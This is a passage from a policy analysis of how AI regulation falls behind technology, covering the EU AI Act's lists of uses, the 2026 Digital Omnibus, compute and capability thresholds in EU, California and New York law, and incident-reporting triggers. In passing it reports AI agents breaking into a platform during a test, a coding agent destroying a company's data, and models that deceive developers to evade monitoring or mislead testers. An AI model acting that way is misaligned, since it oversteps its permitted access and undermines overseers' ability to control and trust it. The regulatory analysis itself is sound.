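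The two kinds of list are also not independent. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that authorities could get companies to disclose more harms in their filings by making those harms expensive for them. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. Banning a practice therefore gives companies a financial reason to warn investors about it, and the filings may omit some harms because the law omits them too.

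## How are lists of uses updated, and how fast do they fall behind?

A company can add a risk to its next filing whenever its lawyers decide to. The Commission can change the EU's list of uses only by adopting a formal act that the Parliament and the Council can block. Otherwise, those two institutions must pass a new law, which is how every change so far has been made.

### The list from 2021 to 2026

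The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its own version in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three texts side by side.

The Council settled its version within a week of ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot can't have influenced it much. The governments removed three police and border uses from the list, including deepfake detection, and added critical digital infrastructure and the pricing of life and health insurance. No scandal seems to explain these changes. The governments also wrote a first set of rules for general-purpose systems. They had been discussing such rules since late 2021, so ChatGPT didn't give legislators the idea, though it probably made them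 more determined. Half a year later, the Parliament's text included detailed duties for developers of general-purpose models.

The Parliament's changes followed the news more closely. The table lists changes to the Act made in response to something already public, including the latest, from 2026.

| Change | Entered the text | Already in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on untargeted scraping of face images | Parliament, June 2023 | Clearview AI's database of scraped photos, January 2020 |
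| Ban on predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Parliament, June 2023 | Chicago police's list of likely offenders and victims, 2013 |
| Exam monitoring as high-risk | Parliament, June 2023 | Students' complaints about proctoring software, 2020 |
| Influencing elections as high-risk | Parliament, June 2023 | Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, March 2018 |
| Detailed duties for general-purpose models | Parliament, June 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
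| Ban on generating non-consensual sexual images | Digital Omnibus, 2026 | DeepNude, June 2019; Grok, from December 2025 |

The Parliament also voted to put the recommendation algorithms of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list, but negotiators left them out of the deal they reached in December 2023. *EU AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, dates the law's enactment to 13 March 2024, when the Parliament approved the text. The law was formally signed in June.

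The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to delay the Act. At the time, the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and several member states had not set up their authorities. Under the proposal, the rules for Annex III would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, or in December 2027 at the latest. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected this condition and chose fixed dates. They postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. The regulation appeared on 24 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, nine days before the Annex III rules would have taken effect.

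The Commission's proposal had no ban on sexualised images. Legislators added one after people used Grok to undress strangers in photos, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the political agreement on 7 May. Parliament held its final vote on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council held its own on 29 June. The ban has applied since 2 December.

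Just over four months passed between the Grok affair and the agreement, which is very fast for EU legislation. Much of this speed was luck, because a bill amending the Act was already under negotiation and everyone involved needed to finish it before August. If the scandal had broken in September 2026, legislators would have had to start a new bill.

In other respects the omnibus narrowed the Act. The European Union moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly, and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience, improves performance or checks quality, unless its failure would endanger people. The eight areas of Annex III and the uses within them did not change.

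### How the Act allows for changes

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or reword an existing one, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. According to *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the systems must both be "intended to be used in any of the areas listed in Annex III" and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed.

To judge the risk, the Commission has to weigh criteria that include the system's purpose, how widely people use it and what data it processes. Another criterion, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, is how far a use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, as shown for example by reports or documented allegations to national authorities. Evidence of past incidents therefore helps the case for adding a use, but the Commission could add one before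 anyone had suffered harm.

It is less clear how the Commission should compare risks. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. Article 7 also doesn't specify which listed use is the benchmark. A use proposed for the list might look riskier than life insurance pricing but less risky than police facial recognition, and both are already listed.

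After the Commission adopts an addition, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. The Commission's power to make additions lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time.

Lawyers could disagree about whether the Commission may add a use to Annex III before 2 December 2027. The omnibus postponed the chapter containing Article 7, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists as applying from that day, but the delegation of power dates from 2024. The answer would make little practical difference, because the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III start on the same day.

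Any change beyond adding a use to an existing area, such as a new area or a new prohibition, requires legislation. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 112* obliges the Commission to check once a year whether the uses in Annex III and the prohibitions need amending. The Commission must review the areas less often, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. These are only deadlines for review, and the Commission can propose a law at any time.

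The restriction to existing areas matters because many of the omissions lie outside them. Companion chatbots, coding agents and general voice generators are not intended for use in any of the eight areas. In the European Commission's first review, only about a tenth of the incidents examined probably belonged to an Annex III area, and a substantial portion of those already matched a listed use. As a rough estimate, additions under Article 7 could therefore have covered well under a tenth of the incidents. About a fifth involved prohibited practices or candidates for prohibition, and the Commission can't add a prohibition by itself.

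### What the first review changed

No use has joined Annex III under Article 7. The review, dated 20 May 2026, proposed no additions, though it put several candidates under observation:

- software for screening tenants
- insurance other than life and health
- debt collection
- AI companions and mental health chatbots
- a wider range of systems in critical infrastructure

Most member states thought it too early to amend either list, because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and nobody had experience enforcing the prohibitions. This is a good reason to wait before judging whether the duties work, but a weaker one for leaving the lists alone. Screening software can treat a tenant unfairly whether or not the Act applies to it, and the Commission had 17 months of incidents to look at. Only about 20% of the 547 respondents to the public consultation suggested additions to Annex III, but the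 Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

The review was also slow. It came nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force, and its newest incidents were from May 2025. The only potential gap in the prohibitions that its conclusion highlighted was sexualised images, which the Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban 13 days before the review was published. If the Commission had adopted a new Annex III use on the day it published the review, the three to six months for objections would have meant that the addition entered into force between August and November 2026, 15 to 18 months after the review's newest incidents.

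Guidelines can clarify borderline cases more quickly, such as when a deepfake tool counts as intended to influence an election. They can't extend the list to a use that its wording excludes, and they don't bind the courts. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification appeared around the time of the omnibus.

### Measuring how fast a list ages

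"Falling behind" can mean two things that are measurable. The first measure holds a list fixed as it stood on its date *d* and tracks how well it covers the incidents of each later year *t*:

coverage of list *d* in year *t* = incidents of year *t* that match list *d* ÷ all incidents of year *t*

A list ages if this share falls over time. To calculate it, researchers would have to date incidents by when they happened, label them all with the same method, and match them to the wording of *d* without later amendments. For the EU, they would need separate curves for the 2021 draft, the 2024 text and the text with the 2026 ban.

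Nobody has published this calculation. The MIT tracker lists an AI Act level for each incident, so its team could approximate the result for the 2024 text. The tracker's published figures fell from 38% to 31%, but this drop doesn't reliably measure the change in coverage because the team probably relabelled old incidents in between. Coverage has probably fallen by an unknown amount, since fraud and scams have made up a growing share of incidents and Annex III covers almost none of them.

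A fall could also have two different causes. If *m* is the share of incidents with a malicious actor, *c* is the list's coverage of all other incidents, and the list covers no malicious ones, then

coverage = (1 − m) × c

With *c* fixed at 50%, a rise in *m* from 30% to 45% would lower coverage from 35% to 27.5%. A fall in *c* would worry the drafters more, because it would mean that ordinary products were causing harm in ways the list did not describe. A useful study would publish how both *c* and *m* change over time.

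The second measure is the lag between the first public incident of a given kind and the law that covers it. Public dates give a rough estimate of this lag for nine kinds of harm. In the table, "adopted" means the date of signing, which was June 2024 for the Act and July 2026 for the omnibus.

| Kind of harm | First public case used | Years until adopted | Years until duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
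| Scraping of face images | Clearview AI, January 2020 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Wrongful arrest after facial recognition | Williams, June 2020 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Unfair exam proctoring | Students' complaints, 2020 | about 4 | about 7 |
| Biased hiring software | Amazon, October 2018 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| False accusations of benefits fraud | Dutch scandal, 2018 | about 6 | about 9 |
| Sexualised images | DeepNude, June 2019 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
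| Voice-clone fraud | Energy company, 2019 | No clear entry after 7 | |
| Companion chatbots and self-harm | Belgium, March 2023 | No entry after 3.7 | |
| Coding agents that destroy data | Replit, July 2025 | No entry after 1.4 | |

For the six kinds of harm that the law now covers, the median lag is about five years to adoption and a little over seven to the start of the duties. These figures are fragile because the cases are a selection, and leaving out the three kinds not yet covered makes the lags look shorter than they are. More importantly, the original Act covered five of the six, so their lags mostly measure how long the EU took to write its first AI law and are weak evidence of how quickly it updates one.

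The ban on sexualised images is the only real update so far. The EU adopted it seven years after DeepNude and about half a year after Grok, so the lag depends on which incident starts the count. If Grok was a new kind of incident because a mainstream platform had built the tool in, the EU was quick. If it was DeepNude on a larger scale, the EU was very slow. The second view seems more accurate, since legislators knew about the Spanish school case in 2023 and still chose a labelling duty.

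For listed uses, the lag can be longer than the table shows. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An authority that was already using a benefits algorithm like the Dutch one might therefore not have to comply until 12 years after that scandal.

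### Why precise lists date faster than broad principles

Legal scholars distinguish between rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h", and standards, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed". Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Annex III is close to a pure rule, while a duty to prevent unreasonable harm from AI would be a standard.

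A rule uses something easy to observe, such as a speed or a product's purpose, as a stand-in for what lawmakers care about. The drafters in 2021 cared about serious harm from AI, and "software for hiring, credit or policing" was a reasonable stand-in because such software caused many of the known harms. When people began using general image and voice generators to harm each other, the purposes on the list became a poorer guide to where harm occurred. A standard refers to harm directly, so new technology doesn't weaken it in the same way. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner argued in 1974 that detailed rules become obsolete sooner than general ones and need more frequent revision.

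A small model shows how often a list is worth revising. Suppose each revision costs *K*, counting the political effort and companies' work to adapt, and that the yearly harm from an outdated list grows by *g* each year until the next revision. If legislators revise the list every *T* years, the average yearly cost is

K ÷ T + g × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when T = √(2K ÷ g). If the technology makes the list age four times as fast, the best interval is only half as long. A procedure that cuts the cost of a revision to a quarter also halves it. Nobody has measured *K* or *g* for the AI Act, but the formula gives the case for Article 7, which spares legislators a full negotiation over each new use. It also shows what the EU loses by limiting Article 7 to existing areas, since the most expensive revisions are the ones that still need a new law.

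With a precise list, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can see that it is covered and plan its tests and budget for years ahead. Under a broad standard it would need legal advice on what a regulator might later consider unreasonable, which is a heavier burden for a small firm than for Google. Market surveillance authorities in 27 member states will enforce most of the Act, and a vague test would probably lead them to treat the same product differently. Large fines make certainty more important. Kaplow concluded that rules suit frequent, similar conduct, because each definition is used many times, while standards suit rare and varied conduct. On that basis, a rule suits hiring software, while a standard is a better fit for harm from general-purpose chatbots, at least for now.

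In the Grok affair, the AI Act had no matching prohibition, but the Digital Services Act did apply. That law, adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Its drafters didn't need to foresee a chatbot that undresses people, so the Commission could act straight away. The GDPR, which dates from 2016, also relies heavily on general principles, and it applied to nearly half of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied. Neither example shows that a standard prevents harm, since X was subject to the Digital Services Act when it released the feature, and the GDPR had been in force for years before most of those incidents.

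The ban on sexualised images combines a rule with a standard. The rule defines the banned material in detail, including a list of body parts. The standard applies to general tools, whose providers need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital explains that these should match the state of the art, so as filters improve, the law will require better ones without any amendment. But providers can't be certain in advance whether their filters are good enough, and the first court cases will have to settle much of this.

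The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that talk of law lagging behind technology mixes up four problems: new conduct may need new rules, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or they may have become pointless. The EU list has examples of the first three. Coding agents may need rules that don't exist, it is unclear whether the entry on elections covers political deepfake tools, and the entry on courts covers a research tool sold to judges but not the same tool sold to lawyers. As far as the record shows, no entry has become pointless yet. Only the first problem clearly calls for a new law, and guidelines or a reworded entry could deal with much of the rest.

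Waiting has a downside too. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are clear, changing it has become expensive. The member states that wanted more experience before amending the list were avoiding the risk of acting too early, but for companion chatbots, which a great many people already use, the greater risk may now be acting too late.

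### The same effect in technical taxonomies

Lists that researchers use to classify incidents also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy built around AI methods from before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", so the taxonomy would still cover 100% of incidents, but users would learn almost nothing from it. A growing "other" category is therefore a simple early warning that a list needs revision, and those who run incident databases could report its size every year.

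The omnibus adds an Annex XIV that sorts AI systems by technology, so that the bodies that assess high-risk systems can state which types they are competent to check. The last group covers agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over many steps, and "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". Agents were already in wide commercial use by July 2026. The Commission can amend this annex by delegated act, without being limited to a fixed set of areas.

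Sidhu and colleagues point out that if researchers keep changing the categories, they can no longer compare one year with another. The MIT tracker's figures already have this problem. Health statisticians face it whenever the International Classification of Diseases changes. When the United States moved to the tenth revision, statisticians coded a large set of death certificates under both the old and new versions, and used the ratio between the two counts to tell real changes in mortality from changes in the coding. Incident databases could do the same with a few hundred incidents each time they revise their labels or the EU amends its list. This would also supply most of the data for the missing coverage curves.

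## Would triggers based on capability or training compute have caught more?

Triggers based on training compute or capability would probably have covered no more of the recorded incidents than the EU's list of uses does. But they would have covered different ones, including some involving general chatbots and coding agents, which the list mostly leaves out. Nobody has published a count, so any estimate of the share covered is rough.

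### How the legal thresholds work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, so they know early whether a law with a compute threshold will apply to them.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, likely counts toward the total along with the main training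 run, because a recital in the AI Act includes all work meant to enhance a model before deployment.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, benchmark results, level of autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the criteria to ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Its developer used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it, partly because it handles biological sequences, a type of data that Annex XIII mentions.

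Designating a model takes more work than applying a presumption, because officials have to examine each model. When the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Legislators first planned a revenue threshold of $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also removed models below the compute threshold from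 the bill, along with the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two thresholds as California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor's amendments removed that coverage.

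### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies have written their own capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the company tests its models for this ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) more strictly and restrict what users can do with it. METR also found commitments to stop deployment if the ability emerges before these protections are ready.

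Anthropic used a capability threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Its tests had not shown that the model could give substantial help with biological weapons, but the company could no longer rule this out. Deciding whether a model has reached this kind of threshold takes more judgement than measuring its training compute.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make these voluntary thresholds a legal duty. Compute and revenue determine which developers must have a framework. Each developer defines its own capability thresholds and must comply with the framework it publishes. The states have therefore avoided listing dangerous capabilities in detail, but a company can set its thresholds too high.

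### Which risks were named in advance

The best argument for these triggers is that nobody has to predict how people will use a model. A developer that must test for hacking ability runs the test before it knows who its customers will be, and the duty applies whatever product the model ends up in. An unforeseen use would fall outside the law only if it also relied on an unforeseen capability.

The record offers some support for this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, tells providers of the most capable models to assess four specified risks, which CSET lists. The table compares these risks with what has happened since.

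| Specified risk | What has happened since July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | No publicly documented attack appears to have depended on AI |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test in July 2026 |
| Cyber offence | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations |
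| Harmful manipulation | Political deepfakes and scams are common, but criminals mostly make them with small, specialised tools |

Two of the four have clearly occurred, and legislators elsewhere had named both. SB 53's findings from September 2025 mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked, had already described models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says these formerly hypothetical risks are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

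Loss of control comes closer to a prediction than anything on the EU's list of uses. Hacking was an old crime, and some listed uses matched known scandals. But in 2023 there was hardly any public record of a deployed model escaping its developer's control. Legislators took the idea from decades of theoretical discussion among researchers rather than from news reports.

But the categories are also so broad that "cyber offence" would match almost any attack involving a capable model. The threat of biological weapons, which is central to these laws and frameworks, has so far produced no recorded disaster. That could mean the safeguards worked, the capability is less useful to attackers than people feared, or too little time has passed.

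### How much of the incident record involves a model above the line

None of the three main incident databases records training compute. The AI Incident Database names the alleged developer, but often lists it as unknown for deepfakes and voice scams. Even when the model is known, its training compute may not be, because most leading developers do not publish compute figures. The ten cases compared earlier allow a rough test against the EU's lower compute threshold.

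| Case | Did it involve a model above 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition arrests, hiring tools, welfare fraud detection, exam proctoring | No |
| Deepfake fraud and the Slovak election recording | Tools mostly unknown, but almost certainly not |
| Sexualised images | Almendralejo: almost certainly not. Grok: probably, though xAI has not published its image generator's compute |
| Companion chatbots | Belgium: no. Character.AI: compute not published |
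| Invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* | Probably not, since the lawyers filed two weeks before GPT-4 came out |
| Replit's coding agent | Probably, since it relied largely on Anthropic's models |

The Belgian case shows how little compute a harmful system may need. The chatbot was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, whose developers trained it on 402 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so

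6 × 6 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^22

which is about 700 times below the EU's line. Image generators can be small as well. The model card of Stable Diffusion's first version, an open image model, gives 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual precision, so training took no more than

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23

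operations, about 60 times below the line. Modified versions of such models can run on a home computer.

The available figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of all recorded incidents that involved a model above the line, although they don't fit together perfectly. About half of recent incidents involve generators of images, voices or video. In Atherton's roundup of 148 recent entries, another 21% involved institutional decisions, economic harms, or robotaxis and other physical systems. If none of these involved a model above the line, at most about 29% of incidents did. Excluding recommendation algorithms and smaller chatbots would lower that figure, while counting image generators inside large commercial products would raise it. The limit is close to the 31% of incidents that the MIT tracker puts in the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk classes. The share above California's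 line is presumably lower.

The list of uses and the compute threshold probably cover few of the same incidents. Of the ten cases, the list covers those involving facial recognition, hiring, benefits and exams, while the threshold probably covers those involving Grok and the coding agent.

A model can also exceed the compute threshold and cause a harm that its developer had no duty to prevent. Google's largest models probably exceed 10^25 operations, but Gemini's hostile message to a student fits none of the four specified risks very well. CSET notes that providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and a regulator could try to include sexualised images or emotional harm among them. California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.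 Nearly all the incidents in the databases are far smaller than that.

### How a compute line ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers train larger models, because more models pass it, including many that are far from the frontier. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so abilities that once required a model above the threshold become available in models below it.

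The first problem is already visible in the EU. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of covered models but leave more of the older dangerous abilities outside the law.

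GPT-4 illustrates the second problem. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and never published its compute, but Epoch AI's estimate is about 2.1 × 10^25, twice the EU's line. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 88.5%. V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives

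6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

which is a third of the EU's line. A score that had required a model above the threshold was available below it 21 months later. The compute fell by a factor of about 6.4, which means that it halved roughly every eight months. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found about the same rate for the years 2012 to 2023. At this rate, an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall below 10^25 after

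8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

MMLU does not measure dangerous abilities, and the resources needed to reach those abilities may fall at a different rate. One pair of models is also weak evidence for a trend, although it agrees with the broader study.

The same trend makes it harder for outsiders to identify models above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI has searched for such models from lesser-known labs by looking for benchmark scores that match those of the weakest models known to exceed it, including the original GPT-4. V3 would pass that test on MMLU even though it is well below the threshold, so the method will flag more and more models below the threshold.

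Running a model is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the price of using models rather than training them, but it matters because users can buy extra performance with computation after training. Suppose a model's attempt to break into a system works 5% of the time and the attacker can tell when it has worked. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

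1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, an attacker whose costs fall 13-fold can afford 13 times as many attempts.

None of the compute thresholds counts computation done after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. He also describes two other ways of gaining ability outside the main training run: building a model into an agent with tools and memory, and compressing it to run on consumer hardware. He still considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening.

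Open-weight models, which anyone can download, pose a different problem. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best of them about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, while Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Some open-weight models exceed the thresholds, so their developers may have legal duties. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor their use of the model or recall it, and Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. A closed developer's restrictions on a dangerous ability may therefore delay its spread by only a few months.

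### Should autonomy and tool use count instead?

In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm, a program that copies itself between devices, that ran on publicly available AI models and adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang cite it in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a critique of New York's RAISE Act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents because the danger depends on more than model size. They think better criteria would be how autonomously a system acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use. They add that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed for unconstrained environments.

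The critique explains Replit's deleted database well. The same model would not have deleted it from a chat window, where a person has to copy its suggestions by hand. The lower EU threshold does not solve this problem, since an agent built on a small model can have the same access to a company's files as one built on a large model.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute is easy to measure and hard to dispute. Under SB 53, a good definition should let developers tell before training whether it covers them, be simple to apply, and let outsiders verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Autonomy and tool use do worse, because a customer can connect a model to a terminal or a bank account long after its release.

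The reply is weaker on verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States, under the 2023 order, set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report or to confirm that they have disclosed every relevant training run. The definition of the threshold is hard to dispute, but regulators largely have to trust the developer's number. Even so, a false number would have to be consistent with records of chip and electricity purchases.

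Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead testers, and that science lacks reliable methods to minimise this. If they are right, their proposed criteria, including autonomy, are harder to apply than training compute, which doesn't depend on how a model behaves during a test. To use "deployment context" as a criterion, legislators would have to decide which contexts count, such as the healthcare and child safety uses that Matias and Zhang mention. They would still have to foresee much of what they need to foresee when writing a list of uses.

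The EU already uses compute and autonomy together. The European Commission states in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it considers designating a model. It calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and Nannini and colleagues found that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026. Designation binds only the model's provider, not other companies that build agents on the model.

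*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the EU's training compute threshold as the most concrete of several ways to identify models with systemic risk, which is a weaker claim than saying that it measures danger. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its provider has to do some paperwork and may successfully challenge the classification. But a dangerous model below the threshold may get no official attention unless the Commission happens to examine it, and California has no power to designate such a model at all.

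California's legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that first appears at twice California's compute threshold will fall below it in less than the year between reviews.

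## Would triggers based on harm done have caught more?

The harm-based triggers that legislators have written so far would have caught fewer recorded incidents than the EU's list of uses, and California's would have caught almost none. A trigger that depended on harm alone might have caught about a fifth of recorded incidents, but the EU, California and New York all attach further conditions.

### What companies must report

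Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The item on fundamental rights could include almost any discriminatory decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) limits it to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The draft also counts serious psychological illness as harm to health.

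California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
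- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The whistleblower rules in California's Labor Code define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, but that definition doesn't apply to developers' reports.

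New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, which halves the number of casualties. But it requires developers to report stolen weights only if someone has been hurt, whereas the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a report if the theft showed an increased risk of harm at the original threshold.

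| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | |
| Applies from | December 2027 (listed uses), August 2028 (regulated products) | January 2026 | January 2027 |

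These three laws are unusual. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 27 provisions that require or recommend serious incident reporting, but most of them leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

### Why harm should be the most durable trigger

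Legislators who use an impact trigger don't have to predict anything about the technology. A drafter in 2021 who had never heard of a companion chatbot could still have written "the death of a person", which would describe what happened to Sewell Setzer in 2024. The EU took seven years to ban tools like DeepNude, and the compute needed for a given ability halves roughly every eight months, but a trigger based on death applies whatever technology contributed to it. The EU's 2017 medical device rules require manufacturers to report serious harm from any device, so they covered AI diagnostic software without an amendment.

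The duty to report also falls on the people most likely to know. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early and have the least incentive to report it. Voluntary disclosure is rare. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in their study. They also cite research showing that American mines had fewer injuries after the law required operators to report on safety to their investors, so reporting past harm can help prevent more of it.

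No one knows yet how slowly these definitions become outdated in practice. The oldest of the reporting duties is the AI Act's separate one for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which has applied only since August 2025. The duties under Article 73 and the RAISE Act have not started.

### Reports that come late, and near misses that never come

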